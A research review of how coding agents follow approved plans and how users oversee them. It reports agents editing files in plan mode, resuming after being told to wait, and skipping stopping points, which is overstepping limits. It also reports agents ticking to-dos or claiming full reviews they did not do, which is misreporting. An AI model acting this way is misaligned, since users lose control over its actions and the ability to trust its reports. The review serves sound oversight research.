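Benchmark contamination, where a model's training data includes the test problems or their solutions, could raise compliance scores if the model had learned from successful trajectories that followed the standard workflow. Liu and colleagues checked whether their findings held on SWE-bench Pro, whose designers tried to limit overlap with training data. Compliance there was 13% lower on average across the models and plan settings.

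The models also worked differently, giving up on reproduction tests early and using existing tests to check their patches. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between navigation and patching without reaching validation.

The drop can't be attributed to contamination, because SWE-bench Pro is also harder. An agent that can't find a bug may never reach validation, even if it is trying to follow the plan. The sample was also small, because Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 of 266 Python issues that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. This left out the hardest issues, so the drop across all 266 might have been larger.

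The experiments come closer to isolating trained habits than either of the other two explanations, because the researchers changed the plan while keeping the model, harness and issues the same. But they inferred the habits from behaviour and didn't examine the training. The reminders only partly test the effect of a long context, and the comparison with SWE-bench Pro doesn't separate the effects of contamination and difficulty.

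### Stronger models and more specific plans

Unlike the standard plan, an approved plan has the user's explicit acceptance and may name files, tests and conditions specific to the task. A model might follow such a plan more closely, or it might have more opportunities to depart from it. The four phases are too coarse to show whether an agent edited the right file or asked before taking a particular action.

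The four models were also not among the strongest of 2026. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied more capable models on the same 500 issues, using a simpler version of the harness. The standard prompt included advice to test edge cases, but the agents could choose whether to write new test files. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% of the issues and GPT-5.2 for only 2.4%, but they solved 74.4% and 71.8% of the issues respectively.

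The researchers then gave four of the models revised prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The share of issues on which the models started or stopped writing them as requested ranged from 36.8% to 93.2%. A model that already behaves as requested has nothing to change, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that it ignored the prompt. For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote test files on 62% of the issues under the standard prompt, so encouragement could have changed its behaviour on at most 38%.

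The revised prompts made no significant difference to the number of issues solved. The totals changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, although three models used substantially different amounts of computing resources. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found losses when they removed reproduction or validation. The difference may be that stronger models depend less on new tests. But Chen and colleagues counted only new test files, and an agent can also check its work by running existing tests. An agent can skip a planned test and still produce a working fix, so a working fix is poor evidence that it wrote the test.

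## What users and developers report about shipped agents

Users of shipped products approve plans for their own projects, whereas in the benchmark runs researchers wrote the plan and nobody approved it. Some users post detailed complaints when the agent doesn't follow the plan they approved. Most of the complaints below come from users of Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. Both products have public places to report bugs, so the number of complaints is poor evidence that they are worse than other agents.

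### Work that starts before approval

GitHub (2026) announced plan mode for Copilot CLI in January 2026. A user of version 0.0.397 asked the agent in plan mode to investigate some missing files, and it began changing things without waiting for approval. In version 0.0.416, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent wrote a plan, edited source files and configuration, ran tests and marked every to-do as done. According to the user, the session was in plan mode throughout.

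However, the user of Copilot 0.0.416 had answered the proposed plan with "Implement the new feature and configure .env file". Under Copilot's instructions, the model should have responded by suggesting that the user leave plan mode first, but it didn't. Since the user had arguably asked for the feature, the better complaint is that the harness let the edits run in a mode meant to prevent them.

Version 0.0.421-0 of Copilot CLI restricted which tools the agent could use in plan mode. Arithmomaniac, a user, reported that entering plan mode cut the available tools from about 47 to four. One of the four was PowerShell, so the agent could perhaps still change files through shell commands, as in Grok Build. Arithmomaniac reported the restriction as a bug, partly because it removed the tool the agent used to track its to-dos. GitHub may have added the restriction in response to the earlier complaints,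 or the timing may be a coincidence.

Cursor's staff have acknowledged several times that the agent can start work before the user asks it to. In *Plan gets executed even if I didn't ask for it*, a thread on the company's forum, they called the behaviour a known bug and said the team was working on a fix. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, they said they had seen similar reports across different models and setups. They advised the user to start a new chat before planning, because the model is more likely to lose the planning restriction in a long conversation. This explanation works only if the restriction was at least partly an instruction in the model's context, since a block in the harness wouldn't weaken as the chat grew.

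*PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)* supports that reading. The model had received a reminder that it "MUST NOT make any edits", but according to the post it made them anyway. Something in a November 2025 version of Cursor's command-line agent apparently did block edits, at least by the route the agent tried first. After Matveenko, a Cursor user, corrected a proposed plan, he saw the agent try to act on the corrections immediately, fail, and keep looking for ways to edit the files.

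The mode can also be unclear. *PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues* reports that the button changed from plan to agent without a click, while the model still received reminders that plan mode was active. If so, the harness may have been applying one mode while the model had instructions for another. *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* reports deleted files and almost 50 unwanted new ones. The user who posted it had asked Cursor to write the accompanying analysis, though, and an agent's account of its own failure may be no more reliable than its other reports.

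*AI implementing plans without acceptance* describes an agent that attributed the message "Implement the plan as specified" to a user who had not written it. Cursor's staff confirmed that plan mode was starting work too early, described the message as hallucinated, and treated the bug as a high priority. Cursor's own software may instead have added the message to the conversation, as it might when a user clicks Build. The model would then have been following what looked like a real instruction.

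In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, a user of Cursor 2.6.11, a build from 3 March 2026, reported that they asked the agent to change a plan and it carried the plan out. The user suggested that Cursor block edits until someone clicks Build. Anthropic says Claude Code does roughly this.

### Old to-do items as permission to continue

A user of Copilot CLI 1.0.12 planned a new navigation bar, approved the plan, and switched to autopilot, a mode for working with little supervision. The user then asked the agent only to add a section to the project's roadmap file describing the work. The agent wrote the section, but then installed packages, changed the files that list the project's dependencies, and began to edit source code.

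One user told an agent to wait and not implement anything yet. The agent acknowledged this but resumed on its next turn, and the user had to interrupt it again. The user suspected that the agent was treating the to-do items left over from planning as a queue, and that an automatic notice about the unfinished task had restarted it.

The agent had some reason to carry out the plan. The user had approved it, and GitHub's documentation describes autopilot as ideal for carrying out a large, detailed plan. A later request for one small task doesn't obviously cancel that approval. But "Don't implement now" does cancel it, and the agent's decision to continue after that is hard to excuse. The user's explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about software the user couldn't inspect.

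If the user is right, this failure is a side effect of putting the list back into later prompts, as Codex does. The practice is useful, but it can make the model more likely to restart work the user has put on hold, unless the harness also records the hold.

### Stopping points inside the plan

AndrewCurioso, in *Plans not being executed faithfully in auto mode*, described three cases from two days of using Cursor. (Auto mode in Cursor means that Cursor picks the model. It has nothing to do with the permission mode of the same name in Claude Code.)

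- The plan was to reproduce a bug locally and fix it only once that had worked. The agent skipped the reproduction.
- The plan told the agent to do a few steps and then wait while the user did some work by hand. It carried on without waiting.
- The user wanted to try a script manually before the agent changed the automated build system. The agent changed the build system anyway.

The user wrote that waiting worked "flawlessly" with Claude selected. Cursor's staff replied that models differ in how strictly they keep to an order or a pause, and that Auto may switch models between requests. They said another cause is that Cursor's builder attempts the whole to-do list in a single run, and that an instruction to wait "won't hold it" if it appears only as a step in the plan.

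This is the most useful vendor reply in any of the threads because it explains how the product works instead of promising to look into a bug. It would apply directly to step 5 of the date-filter plan, "ask before touching the deployment script". The staff advised splitting the plan at the manual step and sending the rest later as a separate request. They also suggested telling the agent to go strictly in order and stop after a particular step. Splitting the plan should work better than any such instruction, however emphatic, because the agent can't run ahead to a step it hasn't been given.

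AndrewCurioso couldn't reproduce the problem reliably and gave no version number. The comparison with Claude comes from one person's experience with different tasks, so it is weak evidence about which model to choose.

### Lists that don't match the work

Cursor users reported to-do lists that did not match the agent's work or the written plan. In *Plan mode - ToDo list does not update*, several people using 1.7 versions from October 2025 found that the agent finished tasks but left them unticked. Others changed the written plan, but the old to-dos stayed. One user asked the agent to update the text of a plan it had already carried out, and Cursor then showed the plan as waiting to be built, with new to-dos. Clicking Build might have repeated the work.

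In *Plan Mode Not Fully Implementing*, a user of Cursor 1.7.44 (built on 10 October 2025) with GPT-5 describes Cursor reporting that a plan was complete when it wasn't. When the user asked, Cursor replied that some tasks weren't done, reported finishing them, and then replied again that some weren't done. Staff said they had received several such reports that week and advised checking by hand instead of relying on the status display.

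In the thread *Cursor keeps ignoring its own To-Do list*, one user's list had grown past 60 items. Another user noticed that the agent sometimes ticked everything at once just before the chat ended. AndrewCurioso saw this too, with the first item shown as in progress for a long time before all the items changed to done together. The ticks may all have been accurate by then, but a list that changes only at the end can't help users decide whether to interrupt the work.

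None of these threads ends with Cursor announcing a fix. Staff called the list faults a known issue and suggested keeping tasks in a separate file, and the threads later closed automatically. Two users wrote that the faults persisted in version 2.0. Cursor may have since fixed them without updating the threads.

### Telling the causes apart

A wrong list on the screen can have several causes, and they call for different repairs.

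| Cause | What happens | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Display fault | The stored list changes but the screen doesn't | The stored list, compared with the screen |
| Failed update | The model tries to change the list and the tool rejects the change | An error message from the tool |
| False claim | The model ticks an item or reports success without doing the work | The trajectory, compared with the claim |
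| Missing block | The harness runs an action that the current mode should prevent | The action in the trajectory, and the mode at that moment |

A missing block on file changes is the easiest problem to identify from a complaint. If a file changed while the session was in plan mode, the harness allowed the change, however the model interpreted its instructions. The main doubt is whether the session was in plan mode, as with the button that allegedly switched by itself.

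When a to-do list looks wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the fault is in the list itself or only in the display. A Cursor 2.0.69 user described this problem in a post titled *In plan mode, models cannot seem to update todo list properly*. Unwanted steps stayed on the list even after the user told the model to remove them. The user first assumed that the model couldn't remove them, then realised while writing the post that it might have removed them without the screen changing. Some tool calls had failed, which supported the first explanation, but the model had also sometimes reported that the list was empty while the screen still showed the old steps, which supported the second. Staff thought a display fault was possible and asked for more details. The user pointed out that even if only the display was wrong, it would be impossible to know what the agent would do after a click on Build.

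One user in the October thread got an error message that the text to be replaced didn't match the stored plan, so in that case the update failed.

The model's repeated claims of completion in version 1.7.44 look false but may have been true. If the agent had finished the tasks but the list hadn't updated, a model that read the list would wrongly report them as unfinished. The user's description doesn't include the files or tool calls that would show whether the agent had finished.

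A harness fault and a model error can also combine to produce a false claim. yurukusa (2026), an independent Claude Code user who collects bug reports, describes cases in which the harness cancels some operations in a parallel batch, leaving the model with empty results, and the model then invents an outcome. Repairing the harness would remove the situation that prompted the invention. yurukusa recommends re-reading the file or re-running the command before accepting that the work is done, or using a hook that blocks a claim of completion until a check has run.

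### What complaints leave out

We can't calculate a failure rate from complaints, because nobody knows how many plans users have approved in total, and people seldom post to say that an agent waited when it was told to. In *Agent does not respect Plan mode*, a thread about Replit's coding agent, one user reported that Agent 4 had ignored plan mode a few times, and another replied that they hadn't seen it happen. Both reports could easily be accurate, even if the failure is rare.

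Agents that start work early may also be overrepresented in the complaints, compared with agents that tick off unfinished work. Users can easily notice an agent editing files during planning, but nothing on the screen shows that a tick on "write a failing test" is false, and a user who trusts the tick has no reason to complain.

### How often agents claim work they haven't done

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one work report from each session, meaning the agent's account of what it had done. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the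 records contradicted or didn't support.

That figure includes errors other than false completion claims, such as blaming a fault on the wrong cause. Yang and colleagues classified the errors in a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 4% misreported whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed.

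Most of these false reports therefore came from agents that had done some real work. One agent added code to restore database indexes, its tests passed, and it reported "All tasks complete", but the code skipped the indexes for some tables. A ticked to-do item for that task would have been only partly accurate, like "edit one file" in the date-filter example. Completely invented work might still be more common than 4%, since the set contains only claims that a user had doubted.

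In one case, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The user noticed, and the agent had to correct the number in a saved status file as well as in the chat. Across the cases, dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the time users spent reading and checking between messages.

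Records of the agent's actions usually contained enough to expose a false claim. Yang and colleagues built a checker that receives the agent's report and the record of its actions, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample. The same model caught 60% when they only asked it to look for such claims. They scored both against their own annotations, so another team's annotations might give different figures.

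#### A test with files to read

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' claims that they completed a task under controlled conditions. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files, such as auditing a billing service for security problems. Each task is feasible, the files fit in the model's context window, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review. Most of the models ran in their vendors' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex.

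The benchmark records whether any text unique to each file reached the agent. This standard is generous because a single line found by a search is enough. If the agent missed a file entirely, a second model classifies the agent's final answer and any saved report as admitting the gap, not mentioning it, or falsely claiming a full review.

Agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed to have reviewed every file or didn't say they had missed any. The table covers seven of the twelve models, with 100 runs each.

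| Model | Missed at least one file | Falsely claimed a full review | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

In OverclaimBench, Grok-4.6 rarely made an outright false claim, but it often didn't mention the files it had missed. That omission would be harder on a to-do list, because the agent has to give an item like "review all files" some status, and ticking it after missing files would be a false claim. OverclaimBench doesn't measure ticks, so this is only a guess about how its results would carry over.

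Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but their users had a reason to look further.

When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, the agents covered more files, but their reporting improved less. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

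These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary coding tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to demand thorough reading, and simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between vendors.

#### False success among failed tasks

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims of success with the final state of the system. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, a database shows whether the agent made the requested changes. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 76% of failed runs ended with a claim of success. Because this is a share of failed runs, an agent that rarely fails could have a high rate and still rarely make a false claim.

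Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may favour false claims when work is hard or tedious, because the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it does not. Advani, however, found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration. Both could be true of different tasks, but it would be unwise to trust a tick just because the to-do item is short and simple.

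#### What the vendors measure

Vendors have started to test whether their models misreport their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety documents) that Anthropic publishes with its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes separate tests for lazy investigation and for reporting flawed results uncritically. Its summary also mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

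Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports a much more encouraging figure from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In a test of code summaries, 4.6% of summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. The two tests set different tasks and count different things, so these results don't conflict, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

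OpenAI's experience also suggests that the problem is hard to fix through training. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The figure might have been higher without the new training, but OverclaimBench has no version of the models without it for comparison.

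### Developers who read the plan and skip the work

Wrongly ticking off a to-do item matters less if someone is watching the agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. The developers put considerable effort into planning. They drafted plans with the agent, questioned its design choices, broke large tasks into smaller ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they wanted.

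They rarely watched the agent carry out the plan, and most never actively looked at its reasoning. Those who did mostly skimmed it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent corrected partway through didn't get back on track, and preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the small size of the tasks made monitoring seem unnecessary. A developer who delegates one function can check the result a few minutes later. Checking only at the end would be riskier with a plan that runs for hours and includes a step such as "wait for me".

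When the work was finished, several developers relied on the plan instead of checking what the agent had done. One reported just looking at the plan and not caring what the agent did "in between". Another had adopted detailed written specifications because checking every step was too slow, and expected the model to follow the resulting task list "blindly". Dhanorkar and colleagues treat this as a practical shortcut based on the assumption that agents keep to their plans. They didn't compare the developers' plans with the agents' trajectories, so they can't say how often the assumption failed here.

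Developers differed in how closely they reviewed agents' code. One read and approved every line in serious projects, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others applied that standard only to established software and let agents work freely on prototypes. Many also relied on test results, which are better evidence than a plan because they come from running the code, but only if the tests cover the right behaviour.

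The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as Dhanorkar and colleagues. The researchers chose experienced users, and expect people who understand agents less well to have more trouble overseeing them.

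## Whether people notice a faulty plan before approving it

Approving a plan protects users only if they can tell a sound plan from a faulty one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people, who judged an agent's plans for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. Half of the plans contained a fault, and participants trusted the faulty plans about as often as the correct ones.

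### Six tasks, three faulty plans

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, in a simulation with no real accounts or bookings. For each task, it wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels of detail. It then turned each top-level step into a single action, such as buying currency.

Four groups of 60 to 64 people differed in whether they could edit the plan before the agent started and whether they supervised its actions. Editing meant rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. Supervising meant seeing each action before the agent took it, then approving it, asking for a different one, or specifying one by hand.

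Everyone did the same six tasks in random order. The table's trust figures come from the two groups that couldn't edit, and its success figures come from the group that could neither edit nor supervise.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Both are in one step, so the agent does only the first | 80–89% | 0% |
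| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 79–89% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | A last step that matches none of the agent's actions | 90–97% | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | None | 94–97% | 95% |
| Return flights | None | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

The TV repair plan had a harmless-looking fault. The agent was supposed to send the user the reservation number after booking the repair, but it had no action for sending anything. In the published run, it submitted the repair request a second time instead.

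### The measure of calibrated trust

For each plan, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plan from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as high quality. A participant's calibrated trust in that plan was then:

- 1 if they trusted a plan rated 5, or distrusted a plan rated below 5
- 0 otherwise

A group's score is the share of people whose answer matched the rating. Groups that couldn't edit scored between 0.03 and 0.21 on the faulty plans, so 79% to 97% of their members trusted a plan they should have doubted.

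The same groups scored between 0.81 and 0.97 on the correct plans. But averaged over the tasks, they trusted 87% of both the correct and the faulty plans, so the high scores don't show that they could recognise a correct plan. The average participant across the whole experiment scored 0.50, which is what someone would score by trusting every plan without reading it.

He and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.72) between a plan's quality and calibrated trust. But this correlation arises almost automatically when people trust nearly every plan, because they are right whenever the plan is good. The correlation between a plan's quality and whether people trusted it is more informative, and it was only 0.06.

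Participants were somewhat better at judging results. Their calibrated trust in the execution averaged 0.64. Someone who trusted every result would have scored 0.52, because 52% of runs succeeded.

### Were the faults fair?

The measure compares participants' trust with the plan's rating, not with what the agent went on to do, and the rating didn't always match the result. In the fully automatic runs, the Japan task failed 94% of the time and the credit card task succeeded 78% of the time, yet trusting the Japan plan counted as right and trusting the credit card plan counted as wrong. The 78% success rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, since according to the appendix the agent can't complete the credit card task without the step missing from the plan.

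The currency task avoids this problem. The unedited plan never worked, and at least 80% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it anyway.

However, the currency plan reads well as English. It tells the agent to log in, then to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with the purchase and the sale listed underneath. To see the fault, a participant had to remember from the tutorial that the agent takes only one action per top-level step. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people miss faults that depend on how the agent works, but weaker evidence about faults that anyone could see by comparing the plan with the request.

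Software plans can easily have the less visible kind of fault. In the date-filter example, a plan to edit one file looks complete to anyone who doesn't know that the report page gets its data from a shared query file.

### Editing the plan

He and colleagues expected editing to make people more critical, much as debugging does. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but their trust was no better calibrated. The only significant difference was on the alarm task, where the groups that could edit did worse. Some participants in those groups had damaged a correct plan, so trusting it then counted as a mistake.

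Average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. All three correct plans got worse, as did the TV repair plan. On the alarm task, the worse plans also made the agent fail more often. It succeeded in 89% to 95% of runs with the original plan, and in 75% to 82% when participants could edit it.

Editing helped with the currency plan. Some participants split the overloaded step in two, and the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. Most participants who could edit the plan still didn't fix it.

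The editing tools may have caused some of the damage. Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the add and split buttons combined, and deleting a step also removed everything under it. Some asked for an undo function. Better editing tools might prevent such accidents, but they wouldn't alert people to faults in the plan, as some research interfaces try to do.

One participant admitted they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but added that a couple had clearly needed another look. They suggested planning, testing, and then returning to the plan. The experiment didn't allow this, since participants couldn't change a plan once execution had begun.

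### A correct plan and the wrong itinerary

The travel task shows that a correct plan can guarantee very little. The user wanted a week in Japan with a list of sights, a visit to the Nara deer park on 4 October, and hotels costing no more than 10,000 yen a night. The plan's three top-level steps were to work out possible itineraries, select one, and book hotels. In the second step, the agent was supposed to show the user the itineraries and "ask users to select one route from them".

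In the published automatic run, the agent selected route 1 and booked hotels for it without asking anyone, although only route 2 matched the request. Only 6% of fully automatic runs ended correctly.

This is the same kind of deviation as changing the deployment script without asking. The cause is unusually clear here, because the software reduced the whole second step to one action, selecting an itinerary, and the automatic setting gave the agent no chance to ask a question. The instruction to ask stayed in the plan that participants read, but no action carried it out, so a reader could have checked every line of the plan and found nothing wrong.

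Many people also misjudged the results. In the fully automatic group, 63% were wrong about whether the trip had come out right. So few runs succeeded that at least 57% of the group must have trusted a wrong result.

Supervision let participants see the agent's choice of route before it took effect. This raised the success rate significantly, but only to 23%. He et al. observed that not all participants noticed that the chosen route conflicted with the request.

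Across all tasks, the agent still got the wrong result in about a third of the runs with a high-quality plan. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right action but gave it a wrong detail, such as the route number. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Neither kind of failure is visible in the plan, so nobody could have caught them by reading it before approval.

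### The cost of checking

On a standard workload questionnaire, editing plans raised participants' ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while supervising affected their ratings of effort and how well they had done. The load was highest for people who did both. They also took longer, so the researchers paid them for an extra ten minutes.

Editing also lowered people's confidence in the plan, and supervising lowered their confidence in the execution. Participants became less sure in general, but no better at telling which plans or results to doubt.

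*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming an agent's work partway through a task with confirming it only at the end. Checking partway reduced the total time, mainly when the agent had made a mistake early on. It made little difference for mistakes in the middle and took slightly longer for late ones. 77% of participants disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. One complained that with a single check at the end, "I don't know which step to check".

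This fits the travel task, where the mistake became visible only when the agent chose a route. People approving the plan at the start could not see such a mistake yet, and there is no need to wait until after the hotel booking to check for it.

### How far the results apply to other agents

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations behind the models in current agents. Newer models probably write fewer faulty plans and will make different mistakes in carrying them out. But the main finding is about the people who read the plans, and a better model doesn't make them more careful. It may make them less careful, because people who have seen many good plans have less reason to examine the next one.

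The participants were paid crowd workers who earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result. They lost nothing if the agent mishandled a credit card payment, and people might read more carefully when the money is their own. Developers approving a plan for their own code also know more about the subject than someone judging a made-up request for a TV repair.

In this experiment, participants who reported more experience with language models were no better at judging plans, and those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging results.

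The three faulty plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so comparing faulty plans with correct ones also means comparing finance or repairs with alarms or travel. If anything, the higher risk should have made people more suspicious of the faulty plans. Participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (a correlation of −0.29), so perceived risk influenced them more than the quality of the plan.

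### How often users reject real plans

The 87% trust rate is compatible with Claude Code users rejecting 39% of plans, because participants in the experiment said whether they trusted a plan, while Claude Code users decide whether to let the agent start. A user can trust that a plan would work and still reject it because they want a simpler solution or have just remembered another requirement.

The rejection rate alone does not show whether users find the faulty plans. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 plans are faulty. Users who caught every fault and also rejected nine sound plans would reject 39. Users who noticed no faults and rejected plans for reasons unrelated to their quality could also reject 39, but only about 12 of those would be faulty. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to rate the plans independently, as He and colleagues did.

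Anthropic gives no separate figure for plans that users edited before accepting. Edits would be useful evidence because they show which part of a plan the user objected to. They would still need to be interpreted with caution, because many of the participants' edits in the experiment made a plan worse.

Still, users who reject that many plans probably don't approve the rest automatically, though even careful readers can miss a fault.

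### Progress bars and visible work

Seeing a plan or to-do list might reassure people even if it contains no useful information. Several older experiments on other kinds of display give some support for this.

Myers (1985), in *Percent-Done Progress Indicators to Enhance User Interfaces*, summarises an experiment in which 48 people each used two versions of a simplified transport management system. The versions differed either in whether they had a progress indicator or in whether the response time was constant. After using each version, people rated their attitude on ten scales, such as "anxious" to "relaxed". They rated versions with a progress indicator significantly higher (p = 0.0006), and 86.1% liked the indicators.

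People prefer to see progress, but these progress bars were also informative. The program updated the bar as it worked, and the bar stopped if the program crashed. Myers argues that experienced users could estimate when a job would finish and plan their time around it. A preference for such a bar doesn't show that people want a display that comforts them without informing them.

A to-do list ticked by a model is less closely tied to the work than an ordinary progress bar is. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents can report their own progress reliably, lists silent omission among their failures. Users who have learned to trust ordinary progress bars may plausibly trust such a list more than they should, though the 1985 experiment can't show that they do.

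In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) come closer to separating the effect of the display from that of the result. In five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, they varied how long people waited and whether the site signalled that it was working on their request. People could prefer a site that made them wait while showing its effort over one that returned identical results instantly.

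An agent's to-do list also signals effort, so it may well have a similar effect. But people can value a service without trusting its results. Someone might appreciate a travel site's apparent effort and still check the price elsewhere.

Progress displays can also discourage people. *The impact of progress indicators on task completion* describes experiments with online questionnaires in which the indicator advanced at different speeds. When early progress looked slow, more people gave up, and they had a worse experience. They were watching their own progress, not a machine's, but a to-do list stuck on its first item could plausibly worry a user in the same way, even if the agent were working normally.

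### Explanations without content

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether an empty explanation raises trust as much as a real one. They adapted an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% if the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

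Eiband and colleagues showed a mock-up of a nutrition app to 30 people in three groups of ten. The first group saw no explanations. The second saw empty ones, for example that the app needed the user's details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". The third saw real ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the system's certainty. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. On most of the other trust questions, the groups that saw empty and real explanations had the same median.

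The app also recommended a salad for someone who disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups.

The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers describe the results without testing their significance. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people who chose the salad after seeing it wanted the best possible result. They may have responded to that promise rather than to the mere presence of an explanation.

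In other experiments, by contrast, explanations made people less likely to follow or trust an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess, with an AI's help, whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), on agents built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, reports that full explanations of an agent's behaviour lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or too complex. Explaining why the agent had done one thing instead of another produced more trust than a full explanation.

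A long plan might put people off in the same way. One participant in the everyday-task experiment called the plans "far, far too detailed" and doubted that people needed to see everything the agent would do.

The stakes probably matter too. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider an explanation's content carefully only when they have a reason to. People might therefore read a plan carefully if it would delete a database, but not if it would only rename a button.

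### Experiments with agents

Few recent experiments vary whether people see an agent's plan. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants rated their trust in plans, and some also accepted or rejected them. The researchers then showed participants a plan's consequences, explained the plan, or offered a refined version. These comparisons can show what changes people's trust in a plan they have already seen, but not how much trust the plan initially created.

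*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) studied people as they planned a task with a language model. On a seven-point scale, their trust in language models in general was 3.62 before the session, and their trust in the system they used was 5.54 afterward. They checked less as the session went on. Many looked at intermediate results early on but hurried in the second half, and accepted results unchecked when they were tired, short of time, or thought the risk was low. Only 9 of their 178 pieces of feedback diagnosed a problem, and most of the rest told the system what to change.

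The displays may have reassured people, but the pattern has other possible explanations. The two trust questions were about different things, and trust may have risen because the system worked well. People also check less when they get tired, whatever is on the screen, as Anthropic's testers did with permission prompts.

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the one needed. It tested two versions of an in-car voice assistant with 45 people. One version told the user its planned steps and intermediate results, and the other stayed silent until it had a final answer. In one example, the user asks for directions to a Mr Bergheim, whose address is in an email, with a charging stop if the battery runs low. While working on the request, the first version announces that it has found him in the contacts.

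This design can measure the effect of feedback as a whole, but it can't show whether an increase in trust comes from the plan or the intermediate results. Finding the right Mr Bergheim is evidence that the task is going well, whereas announcing a plan to look for him isn't.

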